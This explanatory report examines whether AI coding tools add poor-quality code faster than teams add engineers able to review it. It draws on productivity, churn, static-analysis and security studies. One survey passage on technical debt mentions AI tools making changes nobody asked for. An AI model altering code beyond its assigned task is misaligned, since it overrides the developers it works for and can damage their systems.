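# Does AI-generated code add low-quality output faster than it adds competent engineers?

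## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

AI coding tools write or edit code for software developers. A developer types an instruction in ordinary language or starts typing code, and the tool writes new code or continues what is there. The tools run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The first to catch on widely was GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022 by GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily.

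The claim is that AI adds low-quality code faster than it adds engineers able to recognise it. AI has made code much easier to produce, but somebody still has to judge whether it is any good, and people who can do that take years to train. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and forum threads in which working programmers argue about this. Most accounts start from the observation that AI multiplies what each developer can write, while a team's capacity to check code grows only when it hires. Some programmers answer that AI can do the checking too.

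### How a change reaches users

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects any postcode with a space in it. Somebody describes the fault in the project's issue tracker, a shared list of tasks, and a developer takes it on. The developer makes a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect everyone else's code, and edits the files there. Every so often they record a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description. Version-control software keeps every commit, so the team can undo one later.

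When the fix seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main version of the software after others have checked them. Some checks are automatic, and GitHub's *About pull requests* lists tests, builds and code scans among them. (A test runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer.) Then, in code review, another person reads the changed lines and either asks for improvements or approves them. A project can require both the automatic checks and the review. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes settings that disable the merge button until a colleague has approved and the required checks have passed.

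Merging the pull request means accepting it into the main version. The fix reaches shoppers in the next release, a numbered version of the software that the team packages for use. If the shop now also accepts empty postcodes, the team can revert the change, or undo it after the merge.

In code review, Google requires one engineer to confirm that the code does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase to agree that the change is appropriate there. For this claim, a competent engineer is someone who can make both judgements. This excludes the many people who can get a program to run but can't make either.

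### What the tools do at each step

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of tools by how much of this path they cover. Autocomplete, the original form of Copilot, suggests the next few lines while the developer types. The developer accepts or ignores each suggestion and does every later step by hand.

Interactive agents spread from early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several at once and runs the program. According to Gradient Institute, the agent then reads the error messages, writes tests, fixes what failed and repeats until the software works. The developer watches and approves the edits.

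An autonomous agent works without supervision. GitHub introduced one in May 2025 that takes an issue from the tracker, works on it on a remote machine, and notifies the developer when a draft pull request is ready to read. The two kinds of agent are now harder to tell apart, since products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. The table follows Demirer and colleagues' mapping.

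| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing lines of code | Speeds up the developer | Writes; the developer checks | Writes, with or without a check |
| Editing across files | No role | Edits; the developer checks | Edits, with or without a check |
| Commits | No role | Helps the developer | Records them, with or without a check |
| Pull requests | No role | Helps the developer | Opens them, with or without a check |
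| Projects and releases | No role | No role | No role |

Their economic model has a simple formula for the stages where an agent does the producing:

usable output = min(*a*, φ*h*)

Here *a* is what the agent produces, *h* is the time a person spends reviewing it, and φ is how much output a person can review in an hour. If an agent drafts 40 pull requests a week and a reviewer has eight hours and clears three an hour, the team gets 24. Better AI raises φ because its code needs less checking, and if φ grew without limit, nobody would need to review at all. In the model, the remaining 16 pull requests count as worthless, but a real team can merge them unread, and much of the worry about low-quality output is about that.

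### The claim as arithmetic

The claim is that the number of poor changes per competent engineer is rising. This number is *V* × *q* / *E*, where *V* is the volume of new code, *q* is the share of it that is poor, and *E* is the number of competent engineers.

In a made-up example, ten reviewers face 100 changes a week, of which 20 are poor, so each reviewer has 2 poor changes to catch. The team adopts AI tools and the volume triples to 300. The poor share stays at 20%, so 60 changes are now poor. The team also grows to 15 reviewers, but each now has 4 poor changes to catch, twice as many as before.

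The ratio in this example can rise even if AI code is no worse than human code, because it rises whenever growth in volume, multiplied by growth in the poor share, exceeds growth in the number of engineers. A study that finds AI code as good as human code would therefore not refute the claim. For the ratio to stay at 2 per reviewer, the poor share would have to halve, to 10%. The invented growth rates are plausible. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

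Reviewers do not know in advance which pull requests are poor, so they have to read them all. In the example, the review load, or the number of pull requests awaiting review per reviewer, rises from 10 to 20 a week. If nobody works longer hours, each pull request gets half as much time.

That affects how many poor changes get merged. Say reviewers at first catch 80% of the poor changes, so that 4 of the 20 get merged. At the same catch rate, 12 of the 60 would get merged after the tools arrive. If hurried reading cuts the catch rate to 60%, 24 would get merged, six times the original number from three times the code. So *q* before review and *q* after review are different quantities, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

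The ratio can also rise harmlessly. Better tools may let an engineer judge twice as many changes with the same care, in which case counting engineers would understate how much code they can check. A poor change in a script that someone will run once also does far less harm than a poor change in a payment system.

The unit for *V* also matters. Demirer and colleagues find that AI raises the number of lines written far more than the number of releases, so counting lines gives a much more alarming answer than counting releases.

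### Four kinds of poor code

People who complain about low-quality AI code may mean any of four things, and each has its own *q*.

The code may be defective. For example, the postcode fix might still reject some valid postcodes or open a security hole. This is the most studied meaning of "low-quality". *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of 24 studies, found that 18 measured whether the code worked and 13 measured security. Outside the laboratory, a common shortcut is to count reverts, but He and colleagues warn that reverts and quick follow-up fixes are short-term signals that can miss defects and incidents.

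Code can also work perfectly but be hard to maintain. For example, a developer or agent might paste the same postcode rule into five files, so the next person to change it has to find all five. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt. A related measure is churn, the share of new code that developers rewrite or delete soon after it was written. Twelve of the 24 studies looked at maintainability, but mostly by running software that flags suspicious patterns in the code. Observing what happens when someone later has to change the code would provide better evidence, but that evidence takes much longer to collect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), another review, uses an international software quality standard with nine characteristics. It treats correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately because a technique can improve one and damage another.

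Low-quality output could also mean code that nobody has properly checked. This depends on the code's history, so two identical postcode fixes can differ in it. It is also hard to measure. In public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests got independent review either more or less often than human ones, depending on whether the developer who instructed the agent counted as an independent reviewer or as an author reading their own work. Both ways of counting are defensible.

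Finally, the code may be of no use to anyone. A pull request that fixes the postcode fault a week after somebody else fixed it could be flawless and still take up half an hour of a reviewer's time. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) borrows a definition of "AI slop" that fits here. Under that definition, slop looks competent on the surface, takes much less effort to make than it would have without AI, and comes in bulk. The paper stresses that slop can be free of errors and still waste its recipient's time.

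### Counting competent engineers

*E* is the hardest of the three terms to measure, partly because an engineer's competence depends on the code being judged. An engineer who has maintained the shop's checkout for years may be a poor judge of a change to its search engine. No public register lists which engineers can judge which code, so researchers use proxies.

Years of experience is the obvious measure of competence. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), Peitek, Mucke and colleagues gave 37 programmers up to 32 short pieces of code and scored them on correct answers per minute. The usual measures of experience predicted the scores poorly. Programmers' ratings of themselves and signs that they were eager to learn were better predictors. The experiment was small, 27 of the 37 were students, and understanding a short snippet is very different from judging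 a change to a large system, so the result doesn't show that experience is irrelevant to code review. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) found that years of experience can stand in for self-rated expertise in some groups of programmers but not in others.

*Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) reviewed 63 studies that took programmers' experience into account. Among the measures of experience that fit its categories, the most common were level of education, time in employment and self-reports. None of the studies measured experience by performance on a task.

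Seniority is easy to get from company records, and He and colleagues use it to compare groups of developers. But job titles reflect pay, tenure and office politics as well as skill, and Peitek and colleagues cite earlier research in which seniority correlated little with programming skill. Past activity, such as the number of commits, no longer shows that a developer understood the code, because an agent may have written it. In one forum post that Baltes and colleagues read, a reviewer described asking coworkers whether they knew what their own code did, and they did not.

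The numbers available for a whole country are usually employment and enrolment. Employment figures include everyone a firm pays to program, competent or not. Enrolment figures count computer science students, who might become competent several years later, so they are a poor measure of how many people can review code today.

### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial decides by chance which people or tasks get the AI. This should spread every other difference evenly between the two groups, so any difference in results larger than luck would explain must come from the AI. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial with 57 experienced open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

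Randomized trials are the best design for establishing cause, but they are getting harder to run. Some developers refused to join METR's trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed tasks where AI probably helps most, and METR thinks its results understate the speedup. Trials also tend to be short and to measure how long tasks take, so they provide little evidence about whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years.

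A before-and-after comparison with a control group does not use random assignment. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while colleagues who did not change their habits go from 20 to 24 over the same months. The colleagues' extra 4 presumably come from something that affected everyone, so the estimated effect of AI is the other 6. He et al. made this kind of comparison using 451 developers who adopted AI at different times and 113 who never did.

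The method assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues'. If the keenest developers adopt AI in the same month that they decide to work harder, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the extra work. The estimates also vary with the statistical method. Demirer and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by between about 14% and about 42%, depending on the method. Because it is hard to find developers who don't use AI, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They also ran the same procedure on coding tools without AI, to see whether it would show an effect where there should be none.

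Comparisons like these measure *V* well because websites such as GitHub log every pull request, but *q* is harder to measure because nobody logs whether a change was poor.

Surveys can capture how reviewers experience their work, which logs don't record. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) collected 239 valid responses, and 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. This is decent evidence of reviewers' experience, but it cannot establish that AI caused the increase or how big the increase was. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to answer a survey about overload. People are also bad at estimating AI's effect on themselves, and METR calls developers' own reports of large speedups "quite unreliable".

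Studies of online discussion share these limits and are also limited by how researchers find the discussions. Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "ai slop". The 1,154 posts they studied are a good guide to what bothers developers about AI-written code, but most people who use that phrase have already made up their minds, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

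## How much more code is written, and how much reaches users?

The best totals for the volume of new code come from GitHub, which more than 180 million developers use. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual review of its activity totals, covers the twelve months to 30 September 2026.

In that year developers and their agents made 34.3 billion commits, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, also reports 1.3 billion merged pull requests, up from 402 million two years earlier. Growth sped up during the year. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as in September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub dates the acceleration to around June and mentions better models, better agent tools and more work running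 in the cloud, but doesn't single out one as the cause.

The growth rate depends a lot on how GitHub counts. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses 986 million for both commits and pushes, although a push is an upload that can contain many commits. The 2026 Octoverse report gives 12.9 billion commits for that year, thirteen times as many. In April, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted GitHub's chief operating officer as saying there were 275 million commits a week, against 1 billion in all of 2025. That would be about 14 times the 2025 average, while the Octoverse totals grew 2.7 times in a year. The old and new counts shouldn't be mixed, and the Octoverse figures are safer because GitHub recalculated earlier years' pushes to match its current definitions.

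### How much of the code AI writes

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March. They started 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. That works out to about 108 million pull requests in total in March and just under 275 million in September. Pull requests with no detected agent may have grown too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, though agents that left no trace probably helped write some of those.

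GitHub calls its 40% a minimum because some AI use can't be detected. Researchers look for traces of agents, such as a co-author signature on a commit, a branch named in an agent's style, or a file of instructions for agents that the team keeps with the code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for these traces and estimated that between 16% and 23% had adopted coding agents by the end of October 2025. But developers can switch the signatures off, and autocomplete leaves no traces.

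In established open-source software, the share is lower. In *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), AI World tracked a million projects it considers critical and found that the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of all commits to public projects by early 2026.

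None of these figures is a share of lines of code. A pull request that an agent drafts and a person completely rewrites still counts towards the 40%. But Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those made by people alone, and in GitHub's data, 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Agents' share of lines could well be higher than their share of pull requests.

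### What the tools add to one developer's output

Totals can't show how much of this growth AI caused. Activity on GitHub was already rising steadily before agents arrived, and Demirer and colleagues noticed that many people seemed to open accounts or projects only to try out the tools. Their May 2026 study therefore follows more than 100,000 individual developers who had all been making commits at least eleven weeks before they adopted a tool.

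The study combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on Copilot to find when each developer adopted a tool. For autocomplete, it used the date of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot had no other AI feature. For Claude Code, it used the developer's first commit to a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for that tool. Adoption of autonomous agents was easier to detect because they open pull requests from a recognisable account or branch.

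The study compared each adopter with a developer from the year before who had opened a pull request on the same date or in the same week, had made a similar number of commits over the previous eleven weeks, and never adopted any of the tools studied.

The study measures each developer against their own starting level. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 (2.5 times the starting level) and their counterpart goes from 5 to 6 (1.2 times), the estimated effect is the difference, a rise of 130%. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because output jumps for a few weeks when people first get a tool and experiment with it.

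Measured this way, autocomplete raised commits by 36%, interactive agents by 109% and autonomous agents by 34%. Most developers who adopt agents keep using the older tools, so Demirer and colleagues add the effects together, for rounded totals of 40%, 140% and 180% for the three generations. Because people who use autonomous agents nearly always use interactive ones too, the researchers attribute commits inside agents' own pull requests to autonomous agents and any rise in other commits to interactive agents.

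The 180% is an average of individual percentages, so the total amount of code grew by less. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average rise is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only about 11%. Among the real developers, too, the least active had the largest percentage gains.

Two non-AI products served as a check: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs to run. Commits rose 14% among Pro subscribers, which is within the margin of error, and 23% among Docker adopters. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is a ceiling on how much the method exaggerates. Subtracting all of it from the effect of interactive agents still leaves a rise of 86%.

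The estimates are probably too low for late 2026. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues think the rise came more from better models than from users gaining practice. Their records stop in March 2026, before the June acceleration on GitHub.

### From lines of code to releases

The effect shrinks at each later stage of the work. The table gives the percentage rise at each stage, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with Docker for comparison.

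| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | +12% |

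With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines as before, but the projects they worked on put out only 20% more releases. The gains otherwise shrink at each step toward release, but autonomous agents raise pull requests more than commits, which makes sense because their job is to open pull requests. They can't publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues give no figure for their effect on releases. The widely repeated 30% increase in releases is the sum of the effects of autocomplete and interactive agents.

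AI probably inflates line counts, and perhaps file counts, by writing wordier code. But wordiness can't inflate the number of pull requests or releases, and the effect still shrinks even with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. Developers might also have started to split the same work into more commits, but Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

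The Docker results are a bigger problem. Demirer and colleagues write that the non-AI products have much smaller effects at every stage, which is mostly right when they are compared with interactive agents but not with autocomplete. Docker adopters opened more pull requests than autocomplete users and had slightly more releases, and their rise in lines was nearly as large. Even the gap in releases between interactive agents and Docker, 20% against 12%, is small enough to be chance. So there is good evidence that agents raise the number of commits and pull requests, but much weaker evidence that they raise the number of releases.

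The release figure has other weaknesses, several of which push it down. It excludes most developers, because their projects had no release in the weeks before adoption. It also counts all releases of any project the developer recently worked on, so if one member of a ten-person team gets an agent, the team's release schedule may hardly change. And it doesn't measure how much each release contains, so a team that publishes every two weeks might put twice as many new features into each version without changing the count.

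The average also combines very different results for different products. Releases rose 29% for Claude Code users, and 38% for the non-agent work of people who used GitHub's autonomous agent. They rose about 1% for GitHub's interactive agent and about 0% for OpenAI's Codex. Different kinds of people chose each tool, so these figures aren't a ranking.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. The idea is that when a product needs several inputs, a shortage of one limits the whole, however plentiful the others are. The formula in the previous section, min(*a*, φ*h*), describes the review of an agent's work within a single stage. The weak-link formula describes how one stage feeds the next:

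Y = [*a*X^ρ + (1 − *a*)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X is the input from the previous stage, such as commits. H is the work done at this stage, such as checking the commits and combining them into a pull request. Y is the output. Here *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 (no longer the agent's output) that sets how much Y depends on X as opposed to H.

The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The larger σ is, the more easily extra code can make up for having few people to check it. If σ is close to zero, extra code without extra checking is nearly useless, like extra left shoes without right ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

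To see what this implies, set *a* to ½ and start with X and H both equal to 1, so that Y is also 1. (These weights are only illustrative.) Now let AI double the amount of code while the human work stays the same:

Y = [½ × 2^(−3) + ½ × 1]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

If H stays fixed, doubling the code (X) raises output (Y) by 21%. As X grows without limit, X^(−3) falls to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. If H doubles along with X, Y doubles too.

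The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With the same weights, unlimited code would double output if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75. At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling. So anyone who thinks AI can vastly increase the supply of useful software must believe either that σ is much higher than 0.25 or that AI will soon do most of the work in H.

In Demirer and colleagues' data the best-fitting weight is about 0.75, not ½. This raises the ceiling for one stage to about 1.59 times its previous level, but there are five steps between lines of code and releases. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines as before. Applying the formula five times to that increase gives rises of about 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured).

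The match is close, but the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to fit. All five come from autocomplete, whose effects on pull requests and releases are no bigger than Docker's. Docker's effects also shrink, from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, though Docker doesn't write code. Part of the decline may therefore come from how the stages are measured, for instance if line counts vary more than release counts. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have identified the true production process.

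With the same two numbers, the model predicts that the 741% rise in lines of code for interactive agents should lead to about 32% more commits and 20% more pull requests, but the measured rises were 109% and 65%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to agents also helping at the later stages, by preparing commits and describing changes for reviewers, so that H is no longer purely human. If so, the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process, and the gap between code written and software released could narrow as agents take on more of the work.

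How far it narrows depends on what work is left for people. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI still does badly. Others are procedural, such as approvals and meetings. Demirer expects AI to help with those sooner, and suggests that companies move people to the late stages: merging, releasing and maintaining code.

### New apps and the people who use them

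A release doesn't mean that anyone uses the software, so Demirer and colleagues collected data from four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (which offers browser add-ons) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

The App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome add-ons rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026, but that rise began in 2024, before agents were common. New Google Play apps fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration, and Demirer and colleagues suspect that its developers use AI less.

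They then added up how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months. Google and Chrome publish numbers of downloads or users, but Apple doesn't, so they counted user ratings for the App Store. Between 2024 and 2025, total use stayed roughly flat on both phone stores and kept falling for Chrome add-ons. The paper's summary extends this finding to all four marketplaces, but its usage charts cover only these three.

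A larger share of new apps also attracted almost no users. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Among Chrome add-ons, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The share of Google Play apps with fewer than 100 downloads rose by less.

Demirer and colleagues argue that this rules out most ways the extra apps could have benefited users. New hits would have raised total use, and so would thousands of small apps with a few fans each. Better replacements for existing apps might not have raised the total, since people have limited time for their phones, but they should have attracted enough users to pass such a low threshold.

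This last step is weaker than it looks, because the number of apps that reach ten ratings can rise even as their share falls. The share of App Store apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, about a third more apps reached ten ratings. This calculation is rough, because the count of new apps runs to April 2026 and the shares only cover 2025. But the data are compatible with more apps finding a small audience while the total audience stays the same size.

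Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for flat use, and the data can't distinguish between them. The first is that the additional apps are poor, which would make much of the new software low-quality output in the sense of being no use to anyone. When publishing becomes easier, people publish things they wouldn't have bothered to finish before, and many of them lack the time or skill to test an app and improve it after launch. The second is that users are slow to find new apps. Search results and recommendations can show only so many, so when twice as many apps compete for the same attention, each gets less of it, even if the new apps are as good as the old ones. In that case, we couldn't infer anything about quality from flat use.

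The study doesn't measure quality directly. It has only ratings and downloads, which are imperfect signs of an app's value, particularly if the app is free. An app that someone builds for their own family could work perfectly and still fall in the group with fewer than ten ratings.

Timing may also matter, because agents had been widely available for little more than a year when the data ended, and software takes time to be released and find an audience. Releases in the study rose gradually after adoption, without the sudden jump seen in commits, which is consistent with a delay. Some of the software now being written could still find users later.

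The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses. This software never appears in an app store, and much of its code is in private projects. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal records for November 2025 to check how many users of GitHub's autonomous agent could be identified from public activity. Only 24% could, and about 73% of that group's agent use was public. The other 76% used the agent only in private projects, so the study doesn't show whether their extra code reached anyone.

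## Is AI-written code worse than human-written code?

If AI code were poor less often than human code, part of the growth in volume would be harmless. Ideally, experts would judge thousands of changes without knowing who wrote them, then follow each change for years. That would be very expensive, so researchers instead count warnings from code-checking software, measure how soon someone rewrites new lines, or time other developers as they try to extend the code. Nearly all of this work is about code that is defective or hard to maintain. Much less of it covers code that nobody checked or needed.

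### Warnings from code-checking software

Static analysis software checks code without running it and flags patterns that often cause problems, such as an unused variable or an error handler that hides every error. Researchers can run it on thousands of projects, and most of its warnings concern maintainability.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used it to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They searched GitHub for the configuration files that Cursor users keep with their code and found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files and measured both groups every month until August 2025.

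Adopting Cursor raised the number of warnings by 30% and a complexity score by 42%. The score rises when code has many nested conditions, which make it harder for a person to follow. Duplicated code rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

But the 30% increase is in total warnings per project, and the projects had also grown. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines and 100 warnings, and it grows to 13,000 lines and 130 warnings. Its developers have 30% more warnings, but the new code is no worse than the old. This is roughly what happened with Cursor. Once He, Miller and colleagues accounted for codebase size, they found no effect of Cursor on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects, so the code seems to have become slightly harder to follow.

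Developers in the matched projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with handwritten code. The effects were a little larger among projects with no trace of other tools. It is unclear how much a 9% rise in complexity matters, since the score was meant for human-written code. The growth effect should still apply in late 2026, but the 9% figure reflects the models of 2024 and 2025 and could be higher or lower now.

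Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked at individual commits instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits that carried the signature of one of five AI tools, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit, and counted a warning as new only if it fell on a line the commit had changed.

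About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The rate ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini. Of the problems, 89% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain. Only 1,650 commits, or about 0.5%, introduced a correctness problem, such as using a variable that doesn't exist. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the warnings by hand and judged 14% to be false alarms.

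The researchers found that 22.7% of the problems they could trace were still in the latest version of the project. Problems more than nine months old were about as likely to remain as those less than three months old (22.8% versus 21.3%). This may mean developers fix such problems early or not at all.

The study's main limitation is that it has no human commits for comparison, so we can't tell whether 9% is high. The AI tools also removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). The data run to March 2026, so they give a hint about whether newer tools write cleaner code. Dividing the traced problems by the number of commits gives about 1.2 problems per commit for commits more than nine months old and 1.6 for those less than three months old, so there is no sign of improvement per commit. But commits may have become larger over that time, and the mix of tools may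 have changed, so the number of problems per line could still have fallen.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) reports a much larger gap between AI and human code. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. It examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in those with signs of AI co-authorship, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the others. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

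CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, not per line. Agents often open bigger pull requests than people do, which leaves more room for issues, so part of the gap could come from size. But CodeRabbit also treated any pull request without signs of AI as human, and some of those probably contained AI code, which would make the true gap larger. The count dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 models. The count is some evidence that reviewers had more to deal with in each AI pull request, but poor evidence of how much worse the code was.

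Much of the writing on this subject has similar weaknesses. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of technical debt from AI coding tools, concludes that these tools often add to the familiar kinds of debt in code, design and documentation. But 73 of its 104 sources are grey literature, which is material published outside academic journals and conferences, such as company reports and blog posts.

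Static analysis can find an unused variable, but it also can't tell whether a change fits the system it enters, which is a large part of what a competent engineer has to judge. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them. In the survey, 68.6% agreed that AI-generated solutions may harm a system's architecture in the long term. Participants blamed vague requirements, missing context and changes that the AI made without being asked. Others said that AI had helped them clean up and test code. It's easy to agree that something "may" do harm, so the survey result is better evidence of what developers worry about than of how often the harm happens.

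### Security flaws

In 2026, Liu and colleagues also found potential security problems in 5,142 of the AI commits, or about 1.7%. The AI tools introduced about 1.5 times as many of these problems as they removed, a worse ratio than for code smells.

In one case, code that Copilot added to a Microsoft data tool put a user-supplied table name straight into a database query. An attacker could have used the name to insert commands that read or damaged the data. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before a maintainer removed it.

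Most of the 22,687 security warnings were less clear-cut. More than a third came from a single rule about building file paths, a practice that is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the path. Liu and colleagues call these problems security debt because some are exploitable now and others could become so after later changes.

The ratio of 1.5 doesn't show that AI is worse than people at security. A growing project normally gains more potential flaws than it loses, whoever writes the code, and the study has no figure for human commits. CodeRabbit does compare the two, and reports that security issues were up to 2.74 times as common in AI pull requests. That figure is for the worst category, and the size of the pull requests matters here too.

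Earlier work doesn't settle the question. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 40% of AI-generated code had serious vulnerabilities, but it used tasks where security mattered and a much earlier generation of tools. Controlled experiments on whether developers write less secure code with AI help have had mixed results, according to He, Miller and colleagues. AI tools were still adding insecure code to popular projects in early 2026, but it isn't known whether they did so more often per line than people did.

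### How soon someone rewrites it

Bad code should need fixing soon, so one way to judge code quality is churn, the share of changed lines that are reverted or updated shortly afterwards. The company GitClear did much to make churn a popular measure of AI's effects. It looked at about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023 and reported that the share reverted or updated within two weeks grew as AI tools spread. GitClear sells software that analyses developers' code, so it benefits when managers want to measure code quality. Its data also track the industry as a whole, so they show churn and AI use rising together but can't show that people were rewriting AI code.

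In 2026 GitClear and GitKraken, which sells tools for working with code repositories, published an analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, they found that AI assisted about a quarter of commits and that refactoring of old code had fallen by 74% since 2023. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, usually to make it easier to work on. If this finding is right, it would be a problem even if AI code were perfect, because old code gets harder to change when nobody tidies it. It is also one of the few results that cover 2026.

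Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) compare agents' code with people's directly in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They gathered about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. From the merged ones, they sampled 1,560 commits by each of five agents and 1,560 by people, and checked how many still had all their new lines up to three weeks later. After three days, nearly half of the human commits had kept all their new lines. The share was lower for every agent, and agents' code also had more churn, but the differences were small.

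Large commits are less likely to pass this test. The median pull request in the data was 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. If every line has a 1% chance of being changed, a 60-line commit has a 55% chance of surviving intact and a 376-line commit has a 2% chance. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Codex also did worse than humans and its pull requests were no bigger. Agents also worked on different kinds of projects. About 75% of Codex's pull requests were in projects with no stars, against 40% of the human ones, and code in a new personal project probably changes quickly whoever wrote it. Popescu and colleagues sampled across levels of popularity to reduce this problem, but did not compare code within the same project.

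*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked about 649,000 lines of agent-written and human-written code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. At any given moment, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed than a human's line in the same project.

This result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues show why with a hypothetical project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of human code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When they counted every line equally in the real data, the advantage of agents' code was no longer statistically significant.

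The same researchers then tested how much choices like this affect the answer. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same projects, varying such things as how to trace a line after it moves and whether a formatting change counts. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every version. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, 15 of 22 versions showed people changing its code sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as a separate piece of evidence. But one commit can change thousands of lines, and after they accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 versions showed this difference, about as many as chance would produce.

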